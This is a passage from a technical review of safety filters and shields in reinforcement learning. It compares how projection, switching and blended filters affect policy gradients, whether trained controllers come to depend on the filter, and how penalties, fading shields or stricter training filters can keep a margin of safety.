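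Masking also requires the filter to find all the safe actions at every step, or at least enough to give the learner a useful choice. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the policy's range to fit the safe range. The cart's commands run from −5 to 5 m/s² of braking and its safe range here is 2.5 to 5, so a command of a would produce braking of 3.75 + 0.25a. Different commands now have different results, but a command of −5 means full throttle in open space and moderate braking near the wall. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, which the cart's do not, and they note that such a restriction can make the permitted set smaller than necessary.

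Errors in a mask are hard to detect during training. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, warn that an inaccurate shield can discard the best safe action, and a learner that never tries that action can't detect the error. Their shield starts empty and stores each catastrophic state and action in a table so that the learner never repeats it. Each entry therefore requires one catastrophe. They also have to assume that the learner is told which action was at fault, since the real mistake may have come many steps earlier, when the catastrophe first became unavoidable.

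### How projection can bias the policy gradient

Projection can also send the policy's updates in the wrong direction. For a policy without randomness, the usual update multiplies two factors, the effect of a policy parameter on the action and the effect of the action on the return. With a projection filter there is a third factor between them, the effect of the proposed action on the executed one. Gros and colleagues write it as a matrix M:

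∇J = E[ ∇π · M · ∇A ].

Here ∇π is the change in the proposed action per unit change in each policy parameter, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. For linear constraints, M removes the part of the action change that points into or away from an active constraint and keeps the part that runs along it.

Suppose a robot moves east along a wall on its north side, and its filter removes any northward speed. The critic estimates that an extra 1 m/s north would add 3 to the return and an extra 1 m/s east would add 1. Raising one of the policy's parameters adds northward speed and takes away the same amount of eastward speed. An update without M computes a gradient of 3 − 1 = 2 and raises the parameter. But the filter removes the added northward speed, so raising the parameter only slows the robot's progress east. The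 correct gradient is −1, so the update should have lowered the parameter.

The bias arises when the critic rates executed actions but the policy update leaves out the projection. If the filter is treated as an unseen part of the environment, the critic rates proposed actions instead. An accurate critic then gives northward speed no value, which has the same effect as M.

A stochastic policy needs a different correction. If the cart's proposals centre on 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, the projection filter executes exactly 2.5 m/s² about 84% of the time. The executed actions therefore do not have an ordinary probability density, and the log-probability used in the update is not well defined. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased if the learner uses the log-probability of the original proposal with the advantage of the executed action.

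Some algorithms already do this when the designer stores the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimate the value of states instead of actions, make identical updates whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Their proof doesn't cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic gradient.

### Differentiating through the filter

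An unbiased gradient does not stop the controller from relying on the filter. The cart has only one action dimension, so M is zero whenever the filter corrects a proposal. That zero is correct, since a small change to a blocked proposal does not change the return. Markgraf and colleagues show that the loss of information is in one respect worse than with the filter in the environment. There, an imperfect critic may happen to leave a useful slope, whereas M always removes it.

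Two remedies have been compared for policies trained by differentiating through a projection. The first adds a loss proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. This loss can move an unsafe proposal to the boundary of the set of safe actions but no further, because it is zero once the proposal is safe. It also ignores interventions at later steps.

Their own proposal trains a second critic to predict the total of future intervention penalties. This critic can move the policy away from actions that pass the check now but lead to interventions later, so the policy may settle inside the safe set. But the policies settled on boundary actions with both remedies in a test where a point mass had to take the shortest path past obstacles. The best actions for that task usually lay outside the safe set, and neither remedy rewarded the learner for staying clear of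 the limit.

Differentiating through the filter took 3 to 12 times as much computation as leaving it in the environment. The theory also assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, so that each unsafe action has a single nearest safe one. An obstacle that the robot can pass on either side breaks this assumption.

### Late and early intervention

The type of filter determines when the learner loses control and which actions it gets to try. Suppose that the cart coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s. A switching filter that checks ten times a second intervenes when the cart is about 11 metres away and applies full braking. A control barrier function filter that lets the margin h shrink no faster than h per second makes the cart brake at

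(10 − h)/2 m/s²

while its speed is 10 m/s. The filter starts to intervene at 20 metres, where the margin is 10. If the cart were still moving at 10 m/s at 15 metres, the filter would require braking of 2.5 m/s².

Between 20 and 11 metres, a learner training with the switching filter observes the results of its own actions. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this gives it more varied data, while the projection filter's earlier corrections restrict exploration and produce more duplicate data. Krasowski and colleagues add that projection makes the learner try actions on the boundary disproportionately often. Replacing each unsafe proposal with a random safe action would spread the learner's experience more evenly.

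A harsh replacement can also discourage a policy from relying on the filter, even without an explicit penalty. In the one-step example, a switching filter replaces coasting with full braking, which earns 9.50, whereas proposing to brake at 2.5 m/s² earns 9.75. This incentive disappears at the edge of the safety envelope, where full braking is the only safe action, so the fallback does the same thing as the best policy.

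The drawback of late switching is that a slight change in the proposal can abruptly change the executed braking from 2.5 to 5 m/s². Cao and colleagues argue that such jumps make value estimates and policy gradients less reliable. The barrier filter's correction grows gradually, so a penalty on its size gives the learner an early and proportionate signal.

Cao and colleagues propose a blend of the two controllers instead:

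u = (1 − λ)p + λb(s),

where the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. At 10.5 metres, coasting would overshoot the edge by 0.5 metres and full braking would leave 0.5 metres, so λ = 0.5 brings the cart to the edge with braking of 2.5 m/s². If the proposals vary by 0.5 m/s² and the designer accepts a 2.3% chance of crossing the edge, their formula raises λ to 0.58. The average braking becomes 2.9 m/s², and the variation shrinks to about 0.2.

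With λ held fixed, 42% of any change in the proposal still reaches the brakes, so the learner gets feedback on the change during an intervention. The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two actions, and it limits the probability of crossing the edge but doesn't rule it out. Cao and colleagues therefore allow hard triggers for checks on individual actions. The fallback supplies more than half of the blended command in this example, so engineers still need to run the trained policy with the filter off.

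## What experiments show about training with and without the filter

Most of the experiments below compare the same trained policy with the filter on and off, so they can show whether the policy relies on the filter, but none compares margins. The oldest, from 2022, used small simulated tasks. Their main result, which newer work supports, is that a policy does not learn to act safely merely because a filter kept it safe in training.

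### 880 agents on three tasks

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training configuration. They tested every finished agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. In the simplest task, the agent has to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. In the other two, a small spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from a larger one and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s, moving in two or three dimensions. On the way it must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches and is about 0.2 + 0.002d m/s at a distance of d metres.

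The pendulum had one filter, a switching filter that checks recoverability by simulation. The docking tasks had four, one for each pairing of switching or projection with an explicit or implicit check. The table gives the results for agents trained with PPO behind the implicit switching filter.

| Task | Intervention penalty | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps over a limit, filter off |
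|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 200 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 200 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 of 176 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 of 415 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 of 215 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 of 704 |

In 2D docking, the agents clearly relied on the filter, and the penalty reduced the drop in success without it but did not prevent it. In 3D docking with the penalty, the agents did as well without the filter as with it, and on the pendulum they never needed it. Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on a filter. Even within one row of the table, where the ten agents differed only in random seed, some relied on the filter and others did not.

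The penalty may have been too small in 2D. With it, the agents still triggered the filter on about 108 steps per flight. At 0.001 per step, the penalty totaled about 0.11 per flight, compared with an average return of 1.8. The researchers left the effect of the penalty's size for future work.

The pendulum result also has an exception not shown in the table. When PPO recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one, its agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for only 65 steps on average with it off. In docking, this configuration succeeded in at most 3% of tests. In one 2D case, the filter's average correction was 12.8, although the thrusters accept commands only between −1 and 1. The proposals had drifted far outside the usable range. This kind of failure is to be expected when PPO learns from actions its own policy would almost never choose.

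### Why success rates can hide reliance

Success rates alone understate how much the unpenalised agents relied on the filter. In 3D, their success rates with and without it were close, at 0.50 and 0.44, but without it they broke the speed limit on 152 of 215 steps. In 2D, unpenalised agents trained behind the explicit switching filter succeeded in 85% of tests with the filter and 83% without it, but without it they were over the limit on 155 of 230 steps. The success criterion depends only on the final speed, so a craft can speed most of the way, brake late and still succeed. An approver who wants to know whether a policy relies on its filter should count violations as well as successes with the filter off.

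To tell whether training with a filter caused a drop in success when the filter is off, researchers also need to test agents that trained without one. In the same 2D experiment, agents that trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded in 73% of tests with the filter on and 27% with it off. These agents meet Hamilton and colleagues' test for dependence, although the paper says that only agents trained with a filter can become dependent on it. Their training reward included nothing for obeying the speed limit, so training did not encourage them to obey it.

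Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations succeeded in 91% of tests with the filter and 93% without it. In the tests without the filter, they exceeded the limit on about one step per flight. Penalizing the learner for unsafe behaviour seems to matter more than having a filter.

This fits the researchers' ranking of configurations, in which training without a filter and with a penalty for violations was the most consistent. Where training itself has to be safe, they recommend a filter with an intervention penalty.

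They also rank the explicit switching filter first among the four. The next table shows how PPO agents with an intervention penalty performed after the researchers removed the filter.

| Filter in training | 2D success | 2D steps over the limit | 3D success | 3D steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Implicit switching | 0.46 | 148 | 0.92 | 1 |
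| Explicit projection | 0.80 | 153 | 0.89 | 6 |
| Implicit projection | 0.77 | 156 | 0.00 | 78 |

The differences in 2D success are hard to interpret because success rates vary a good deal even when averaged over ten agents. The paper includes four sets of 2D agents trained without a filter and with a violation penalty. According to the paper, these sets differ only in which filter the researchers switched on for the final test, yet their success rates with the filter off were 0.68, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.93. A gap of 0.09 between two filters is well within that spread. The violation counts are much stronger evidence for the ranking, since only the explicit switching filter produced agents that kept to the limit in both tasks.

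### Separating the penalty from the filter

Yang and colleagues trained four policies for a simulated robot: one with a penalty, one with a projection filter, one with both, and one with neither safety measure. The robot moves in a plane, can stop instantly, and has to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls, all placed at random. They tested each policy in over 1,000 random environments.

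| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did very well until the researchers removed the filter. It then did worse than the policy trained with no safety measure, which had at least received a small penalty for colliding with obstacles. This is the strongest recent confirmation that a policy can come to rely on a filter if it isn't penalised when the filter intervenes.

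Adding the penalty almost removed the problem, and the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Without a filter at run time, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded only 0.8 percentage points more often than the one trained with the penalty alone, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 tests each. The filter made training safer and learning faster.

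The filter may also have helped the policy cope with disturbances. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random error in the robot's velocity whose standard deviation was 20% of the robot's top speed. Without a filter at run time, success fell to 91.7% for the policy trained with both measures and to 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone. The policy that kept its filter stayed at 99.0%. The four-point gap between the first two is larger than chance variation in the tests alone would produce, but the researchers report no spread across training runs, so a different random seed might change it.

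Their penalty has two parts. One grows with how far the proposed velocity violates the barrier condition, and the other with the difference between the proposed and filtered velocities. The researchers multiplied the sum by 100, whereas reaching the goal earned 1 and a step straight towards it at top speed earned 20. A policy that relied on this filter therefore lost a lot of reward, unlike in the docking tasks. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the penalty's size, but together they suggest that a designer should check how much reward a policy would lose by constantly relying on its filter.

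Even the policy trained with both measures failed in 7.3% of tests without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it. That difference is a reason to keep the filter on systems where a collision would be serious. The researchers ran policies trained with both measures on a Unitree G1 humanoid without the filter, because a humanoid robot has little computing time to spare and its sensors are noisy. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs, including steps 0.3 metres high on which it caught its feet when running a policy trained without the safety measures. These runs show that the method can transfer to hardware, but they do not give a failure rate.

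### A penalty that did not replace experience

An earlier experiment, reported in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), had a less encouraging result. It trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors, collects apples of its own colour and tries not to run into the other snake. While the snake moves down a corridor, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each turn at the next crossing, and blocks turns for which it is above a threshold.

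Some agents trained without a shield, some with a plain shield that only blocked actions, and others with an "informed shield" that also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action. All agents received −100 for losing a game. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each trained agent won in the version where the reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
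|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Plain shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one won most often. Penalising blocked actions helped the agents trained with a shield, but they still won less often. The same pattern appeared with a more cautious agent, whose reward favoured eating apples.

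Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was hard to learn from because of its timing. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, whereas an agent behind an informed shield loses them for turns that might lead to a crash several moves later, without ever reaching the crash. The form of the penalty could also matter, since it was the same for every blocked turn in Snake but shrank in the robot experiment as the proposed action approached a safe one.

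With the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a range that chance could explain. If the shield will always be running, these results give little reason to prefer one kind of training over another. During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one, but the shielded agents were weaker players once the shield was removed. The table reports one trained agent per row, so it can't show how much the outcome depends on the random seed.

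### Fading the shield out

If a shielded learner lacks experience of unsafe actions, a designer can introduce that experience gradually. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six small grid tasks in which the agent can't observe its full situation. In one, it has to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. The shield requires information about which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

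Agents first trained behind the shield for 1,000 episodes. For some, the shield was then removed at once. For others, it was applied with probability p at each decision, and p was gradually lowered from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, counting at most one per episode and averaged across the six tasks. All of these agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

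| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

When a plain shield is always on, the learner receives no penalty for unsafe proposals. Fading the shield introduces a penalty gradually, which gives the policy time to adapt while it still has some protection. Suppose the cart's learner keeps proposing to coast at 10.5 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, and a crash carries a penalty of 100. The expected penalty for proposing to coast is 5 when the shield works 95% of the time and 50 when it works half the time.

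The 27 violations during learning are low partly because the shield was still active for much of the fade. The five violations afterwards are better evidence that the policy had learned to act safely without it. But some violations remained, and the method needs actual violations to work, so it should be used in a simulator. Fading also teaches the learner only to avoid unsafe actions, so a safe action that brings the system to the edge of the envelope is not penalized at any value of p.

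Agents whose shield was suddenly removed after training committed about half as many violations as agents trained without one, which seems to contradict the Snake results. The results probably differ because an unshielded agent can learn Snake more easily than these tasks. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 with it. These tasks give a reward only at the goal, which an agent that keeps crashing seldom reaches. In Snake, the unshielded agent earned frequent rewards from apples. A shield is therefore most useful in training when unsafe actions would otherwise end most episodes before the agent had learned anything.

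Carr and colleagues also describe a task in which shielding made little difference. The agent had to reach an escape door ahead of a faster robot. The shield often did not restrict the agent, and the collisions it prevented were so unlikely that an unshielded agent rarely collided.

### Partial shielding with noisy sensors

A shield can also let some unsafe actions through throughout training. In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot to lead a person who holds a rigid harness. The shield predicts the area that the robot and the person will occupy during the next step and compares it with readings from a laser range sensor. It multiplies the probability of every action that would cause a collision by a factor β, so β = 0 blocks those actions completely and β = 1 has no effect.

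If a policy assigns 80% probability to unsafe actions, rescaling reduces that to 67% with β = 0.5 and to 29% with β = 0.1. The learner still experiences collisions, but less often.

The researchers trained policies in simulated buildings with different values of β and then tested them with the shield fully on. They did this once with ideal sensors and once with added noise. The table gives the share of test episodes without a collision.

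| β in training | Shield in the test | Ideal sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Learning failed | Learning failed |
| 0.1 | On | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | On | 84% | 84% |
| 0.9 | On | 88% | 64% |
| 1 | On | 92% | 72% |
| 1 | Off | 32% | 52% |

Learning failed whenever the shield blocked unsafe actions completely, which Kim and colleagues attribute to too little exploration. With ideal sensors, the choice of β otherwise made little difference. With noisy sensors, β = 0.5 produced the best policy, and they conclude that mild shielding in training helps a policy adapt to a shield that makes mistakes.

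That conclusion is plausible but rests on inconsistent results. With noisy sensors, β = 0.9 gave a worse result than no shielding in training, although one would expect its result to fall between those for β = 0.5 and β = 1. Without any shield, the policy for noisy sensors had fewer collisions than the one for ideal sensors. Both unexpected results suggest that training runs varied widely, but the table doesn't report this variation.

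The experiment doesn't test whether the policies came to rely on the filter, because the researchers planned to keep the shield and never switched it off for the policies that had trained with it. On the real robot, they combined a policy trained at β = 0.5 with a shield that completely blocked unsafe actions. The robot led a sighted person wearing an eye mask along three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision.

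### A learner that uses the filter as a floor

Some designers plan from the start to keep the filter, so that the learner can optimize mainly for performance. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Learning When to Act*, where the learner balances an inverted pendulum (a pole on a cart) or a small simulated quadrotor. At each decision, it chooses a command and how long to hold it. Performance and safety conflict directly in this problem, because longer holds save computing and communication but leave an unstable system uncorrected for longer.

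The filter predicts the state at the end of the proposed hold. If a critical quantity, such as the pendulum's angle, would pass a threshold, a conventional fallback takes over and updates its command at the shortest interval. Each takeover subtracts 100 from the learner's reward. The reward also includes a bonus for long holds, scaled by a weight between 0.25 and 16.

Raising the weight pushed the learner towards longer holds, as intended. On the pendulum, the best policy from deep Q-learning (DQN) held its commands for 0.397 seconds on average, compared with 0.202 seconds for a classical rule based on a stability proof. At high weights, however, the learner's proposals began to trigger the filter continually, and the reward fell. The researchers avoided this by keeping the version of the policy saved at the peak of training. The final version from the same training run could behave quite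 differently, so an approver should check that the tested version is the one that goes into service.

The policies trained with SAC had the filter on throughout training, but they never triggered it in the final tests under normal conditions, at any weight. The large penalty probably contributed to this, as it did in the robot navigation experiment. When Haroon and colleagues changed the systems' mass by up to 30% or added disturbances, the filter corrected for changes the policy could not handle. Removing the filter shortened the average hold by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 and let the systems stray further from their targets.

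In the docking experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO, an on-policy algorithm, benefited more from a filter in training than SAC, an off-policy one. Haroon and colleagues found the opposite. On the pendulum, PPO either settled on very short holds or kept running into the filter, and its best average hold was about 0.09 seconds. They argue that off-policy algorithms learn better from rare, large penalties because they can replay those moments many times.

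Neither result supports a general rule. Hamilton and colleagues note that the developers of the docking rewards had tuned them for PPO. SAC docked successfully in at most 11% of tests in any configuration, so its success rates are weak evidence about the filter's effect.

### Adding a filter to a policy that never trained with one

The opposite mismatch occurs when engineers add a filter to a policy that was trained without one. The filter's corrections could push the policy into states it did not encounter in training or stop it from completing its task. Several of the experiments above include this case, though seldom as their main subject.

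In the docking experiments, PPO agents were trained with a violation penalty and no filter, then tested with each of the four filters. In seven of the eight combinations of filter and task, switching on the filter changed the success rate by less than three percentage points. In the three of those seven that used a projection filter, the filter corrected the agents on 62 to 138 steps per flight, although without a filter the same agents broke a limit on only about one step per flight. Nearly all of those corrections were unnecessary, but they did no visible harm.

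The eighth combination was the implicit projection filter in 3D docking. The agents succeeded in 80% of tests with the filter off and 3% with it on. The filter intervened at every step. Agents that had trained with this filter did no better with it on. Three different configurations had identical average returns and average flight lengths, so the filter evidently determined the flight whatever the agent proposed. Training with such a filter can't help, because the fault lies in the filter. Testing the filter on a competent policy trained without it would reveal the fault before anyone spends time training with it.

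In the other experiments, adding a shield to a policy trained without one improved results. In Snake, wins rose from 870 to 913. For the guide robot, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 32% to 92% with ideal sensing and from 52% to 72% with noisy sensors. With noisy sensors, though, the policy trained with partial shielding reached 84%. A mismatch between training and deployment may therefore matter more when the filter itself makes errors, because a policy trained with an unreliable filter can learn to leave it easier decisions.

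Yang and colleagues give the mismatch as one reason for their method, arguing that a filter can make a system overly conservative when the policy does not account for it. Their experiment does not test this, because they never added a filter to the two policies trained without one.

### How near the edge the policies ran

Results on filter reliance are reasonably consistent. A policy trained with an unpenalised filter is often unsafe without it. Penalties reduce this problem, sometimes almost completely, and gradually fading out the filter also reduces it in small tasks. There is very little evidence on margin. Könighofer and colleagues observed that the agents trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off the other snake, which means playing close to it, but they did not report distances. Yang and colleagues plotted the barrier function h, which here is the distance to the obstacle,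 for a run of the humanoid, but did not compare it across training methods. Haroon and colleagues built a margin into the filter by setting its threshold for the pendulum 1.9 degrees inside the angle at which the fallback would run out of force. They reported how often the filter intervened, but that does not show how close the pendulum came to the threshold the rest of the time.

The docking results suggest that the unpenalised agents behind the explicit switching filter in 2D spent most of the flight at or near the speed limit. They took an average of 349 one-second steps, and the filter intervened on 242 of them. A spacecraft that starts 125 metres away and flies exactly at the limit reaches the docking region after about 310 seconds.

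The agents' returns are consistent with this. In the final tests, the penalty for each step over the speed limit was 0.1 plus an amount that grew with the excess speed. The agents' average return of −22.5 is about what they would get if every intervention came with the 0.1 penalty and almost nothing for excess speed. The filter seems to have held the craft very slightly above the limit for about 70% of the flight. This behavior combines boundary-riding with reliance on the filter, and the 85% success rate does not show either one.

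With the intervention penalty, the agents averaged 710 steps per flight. Even if every failed flight lasted the maximum of 1,000 steps, the successful ones averaged at least 670, which is less than half the average speed of a craft that flies right at the speed limit. The intervention penalty apparently led these agents to fly well below the limit. The paper's reward table suggests that the penalty for excess speed may have applied in training too. If so, relying on this filter reduced the reward by about 0.1 per step instead of 0.001, which would help explain why the intervention penalty worked here but not with the implicit switching filter in 2D.

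However, an average speed does not give the smallest margin. With the filter off, the same penalised agents still exceeded the limit on about one step per flight, so at some moments they had no margin. None of the experiments measured how much weaker the thrusters, or any other fallback, could have been at those moments without recovery failing.

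## Training the controller to keep a reserve of margin

A learner can avoid every intervention and still run exactly at the edge of the enforced set, because a penalty on interventions is zero there. A controller's reserve is the margin it keeps beyond what its deployed filter enforces. To create a reserve, the designer has to make the edge less rewarding or keep the learner away from it during training.

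### A penalty for being near the edge

The most direct method subtracts an amount that grows as the margin m shrinks. If the cart's task reward is simply its speed v, the total is

reward per second = v − w × max(0, 1 − m/m₀).

The penalty begins when the margin drops below m₀ and reaches its full weight w at the edge of the envelope. Suppose the cart is 10 metres from the wall and m₀ is 4 metres. The table gives the speed that earns the most reward at that moment and the margin at that speed under the nominal model.

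| Weight w | Best speed (m/s) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 4.0 |

Penalty weights w up to 2 have no effect on the best speed. Near the edge, each extra metre of margin lowers the cart's speed by 0.5 m/s but reduces the penalty by only w/4, so giving up speed for margin doesn't increase the total reward until w exceeds 2. Even a weight of 2.2 is too small, because the margin budget requires about 2 metres at 9.1 m/s. Doubling the reward for speed would double the threshold to 4, and every weight in the table would then leave the cart at the edge.

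The designer has to recheck the penalty weight whenever the task reward changes. The penalty guarantees nothing by itself, so the filter still has to enforce the margin budget.

### A penalty that rises as a cost budget runs out

Learning algorithms for cost budgets have a similar gap, since many of them penalise a policy only after it exceeds the budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a version of PPO called IP3O that starts earlier. Let x be the expected cost minus the budget. IP3O adds to the training loss

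ηx if x ≥ 0, and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

This term is negative below the budget, so it acts as a bonus for staying under it. The bonus is at most ηα, which keeps the learner from abandoning the task to collect more.

The formula also gives the expected reserve. Let λ be the return the policy gains per unit of extra cost. The policy settles where λ equals the slope of the penalty, ηe^(x/α). If λ stays roughly constant, this point is α ln(η/λ) below the budget. With η ten times λ, the reserve is 1.15 units of cost for α = 0.5 and 0.23 units for α = 0.1. Both reserves are small compared with the budget of 25 in Hazra and colleagues' main experiments.

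Their results fit this. In two simulated running tasks, α = 0.5 kept the policy within its budget at a reasonable reward, while α = 0.1 earned more reward but often went over budget. Values above 0.5 brought little improvement. Across three sets of benchmarks, IP3O generally kept to its budget as well as or better than eight other safe learning methods, but the researchers chose a different α for each set.

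According to a theorem in the IP3O paper, the method's loss function has the same solution as the original problem whenever η is at least the largest multiplier. When the budget binds, this can be exactly true only if η equals that multiplier. With a larger η, moving slightly under the budget adds more to the bonus than it takes from the return, so the optimum lies inside the budget. This helps a designer who wants a reserve, and a second theorem in the paper bounds the lost return.

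IP3O keeps a reserve of cost rather than distance, so to get margin from it, the designer has to define the cost as time spent too near the edge of the safety envelope.

### A stricter filter in training than in deployment

The designer can also leave the reward unchanged and train behind a filter that intervenes earlier than the deployed one. At 10 m/s, the cart's deployed filter enforces 2.31 metres of margin and takes over 12.31 metres from the wall. A training filter that requires one metre more takes over at 13.31 metres. At 10 metres from the wall, the extra metre lowers the permitted speed from 8.95 m/s to 8.46 m/s.

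A policy that keeps to the stricter limit in service has a metre in reserve. When the delay and the range error from the margin budget are both present, the fallback can then stop the cart with braking of 4.13 m/s², instead of the 4.5 m/s² it would need without the reserve.

Training with a stricter filter than the deployed one preserves a reserve of margin only if the policy learns to brake by itself. A policy that has learned to hold full throttle until the training filter brakes will do the same with the deployed filter, and the cart will run a metre closer to the wall before it is stopped. The reserve is then gone from the first trip, and the policy is in states it never visited in training. Training should therefore also penalize the policy when the filter intervenes, and engineers should measure the margin again with the deployed filter in place.

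The reserve also disappears if training later continues under the looser filter. Speeds between 8.46 and 8.95 m/s then bring more reward without triggering an intervention, so the policy learns to use them. Fine-tuning must therefore use the stricter filter to preserve the reserve.

A fixed extra metre also has the drawback of stopping the cart a metre further from the wall even at walking pace. An allowance of 0.1v avoids this because it gives the same metre at 10 m/s but shrinks to zero as the cart comes to rest.

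Sometimes the designer wants the filter to loosen over time. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) start with little data and a learned model of the system made up of several neural networks. They treat the model as unreliable where the networks' predictions disagree, and train the filter to avoid both failures and these regions. As the controller collects data with the filter active, the model improves, so the extra caution that covers model error shrinks and the next filter can permit more.

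Eisele and colleagues compared this method with three others on a cart-pole task and a simulated two-legged walker, using ten random seeds. It reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100, with no more than one failure per seed on the cart-pole. A similar method without a safety mechanism achieved higher return on both tasks. On the walker, their method's return stopped improving, which they link to the difficulty of extending the reliable region in 17 dimensions. The filter is also only as trustworthy as the model's uncertainty estimates. They retrain the controller from scratch in every round, so cautious behavior learned in one round need not carry over to the next.

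### Training under disturbance

Disturbances during training can make it less rewarding to operate at the edge of the safety envelope, even without a penalty for being near the edge. For this to work, the controller must lose reward when a disturbance hits it there, and its total loss depends on how often that happens.

Suppose the cart trains without a filter and approaches the wall at 10 m/s. On one trip in 10,000, its brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. If the cart always starts braking 1.11 metres earlier and plans for 4.5 m/s², it avoids a crash on that one trip but takes 0.11 seconds longer on every trip. The best policy therefore keeps the extra distance only if the penalty for a crash is greater than the penalty for about 1,100 seconds of trip time. Even then, a learner that trains for a few thousand trips may never encounter the fault.

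With an adversary, training no longer depends on how often weak brakes occur by chance. The adversary is a second learner that chooses the disturbance and is rewarded for causing crashes, so it will weaken the brakes on every trip. A crash penalty of only 0.11 seconds is then enough to make earlier braking worthwhile. But the cart still gains nothing by preparing for brakes weaker than 4.5 m/s² if the adversary can't weaken them that far. A poorly trained adversary may also miss the worst disturbance within its limits.

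When the controller trains behind a filter that withstands these disturbances, the cart no longer crashes, so the controller loses its incentive to keep a reserve of margin. The filter then has to provide the protection.

### One robust filter for both phases

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes that approach in a game between two four-legged robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a field measuring 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot closing faster on its opponent is at fault.

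The researchers first train a fallback against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail, along with a network that estimates how safe each action is. They use both to build a filter that looks for the nearest action with an acceptable safety estimate and uses the fallback if it finds none. They then train the playing policy behind this filter, against current and earlier versions of its opponents, and keep the same filter in deployment. They do not penalize the playing policy when the filter intervenes.

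Their theorem concerns exploitability, which is how much a policy's result can fall below the value of the game when its opponent plays to beat it. If both players have perfect filters, where a safe action now has to be safe whatever the opponent does, then an equilibrium of the filtered game, run through the same filters, is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. This is because the filters pass a safe policy's actions unchanged. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, that player could make the same gain in the filtered game, so the filtered game would not have been at equilibrium.

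This extends the single-learner result of Oh and colleagues to settings with opponents, though it guarantees zero exploitability only against opponents that also play safely. An unsafe opponent can't make a perfectly filtered robot fail, but it may have winning moves that no safe player would try.

In simulation, the researchers compared their method with four others that learn safety and the task together. They also tested those four with the filter added after training. The table shows results for their method and two of the other four. In the symmetric game, both robots try to score, while in the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends.

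| Training | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same filter in training and service | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added afterwards | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| The same, filter added afterwards | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

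Adding the filter after training made robots safer in most cases but did little to improve their play, and in the asymmetric game three of the four methods won less often with it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the policies repeatedly proposing actions that the filter has to correct. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent in the pool had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate against their method, compared with a gap of at least 54 points against every alternative. An opponent trained specifically to beat the method might do better, so these figures are lower bounds on exploitability.

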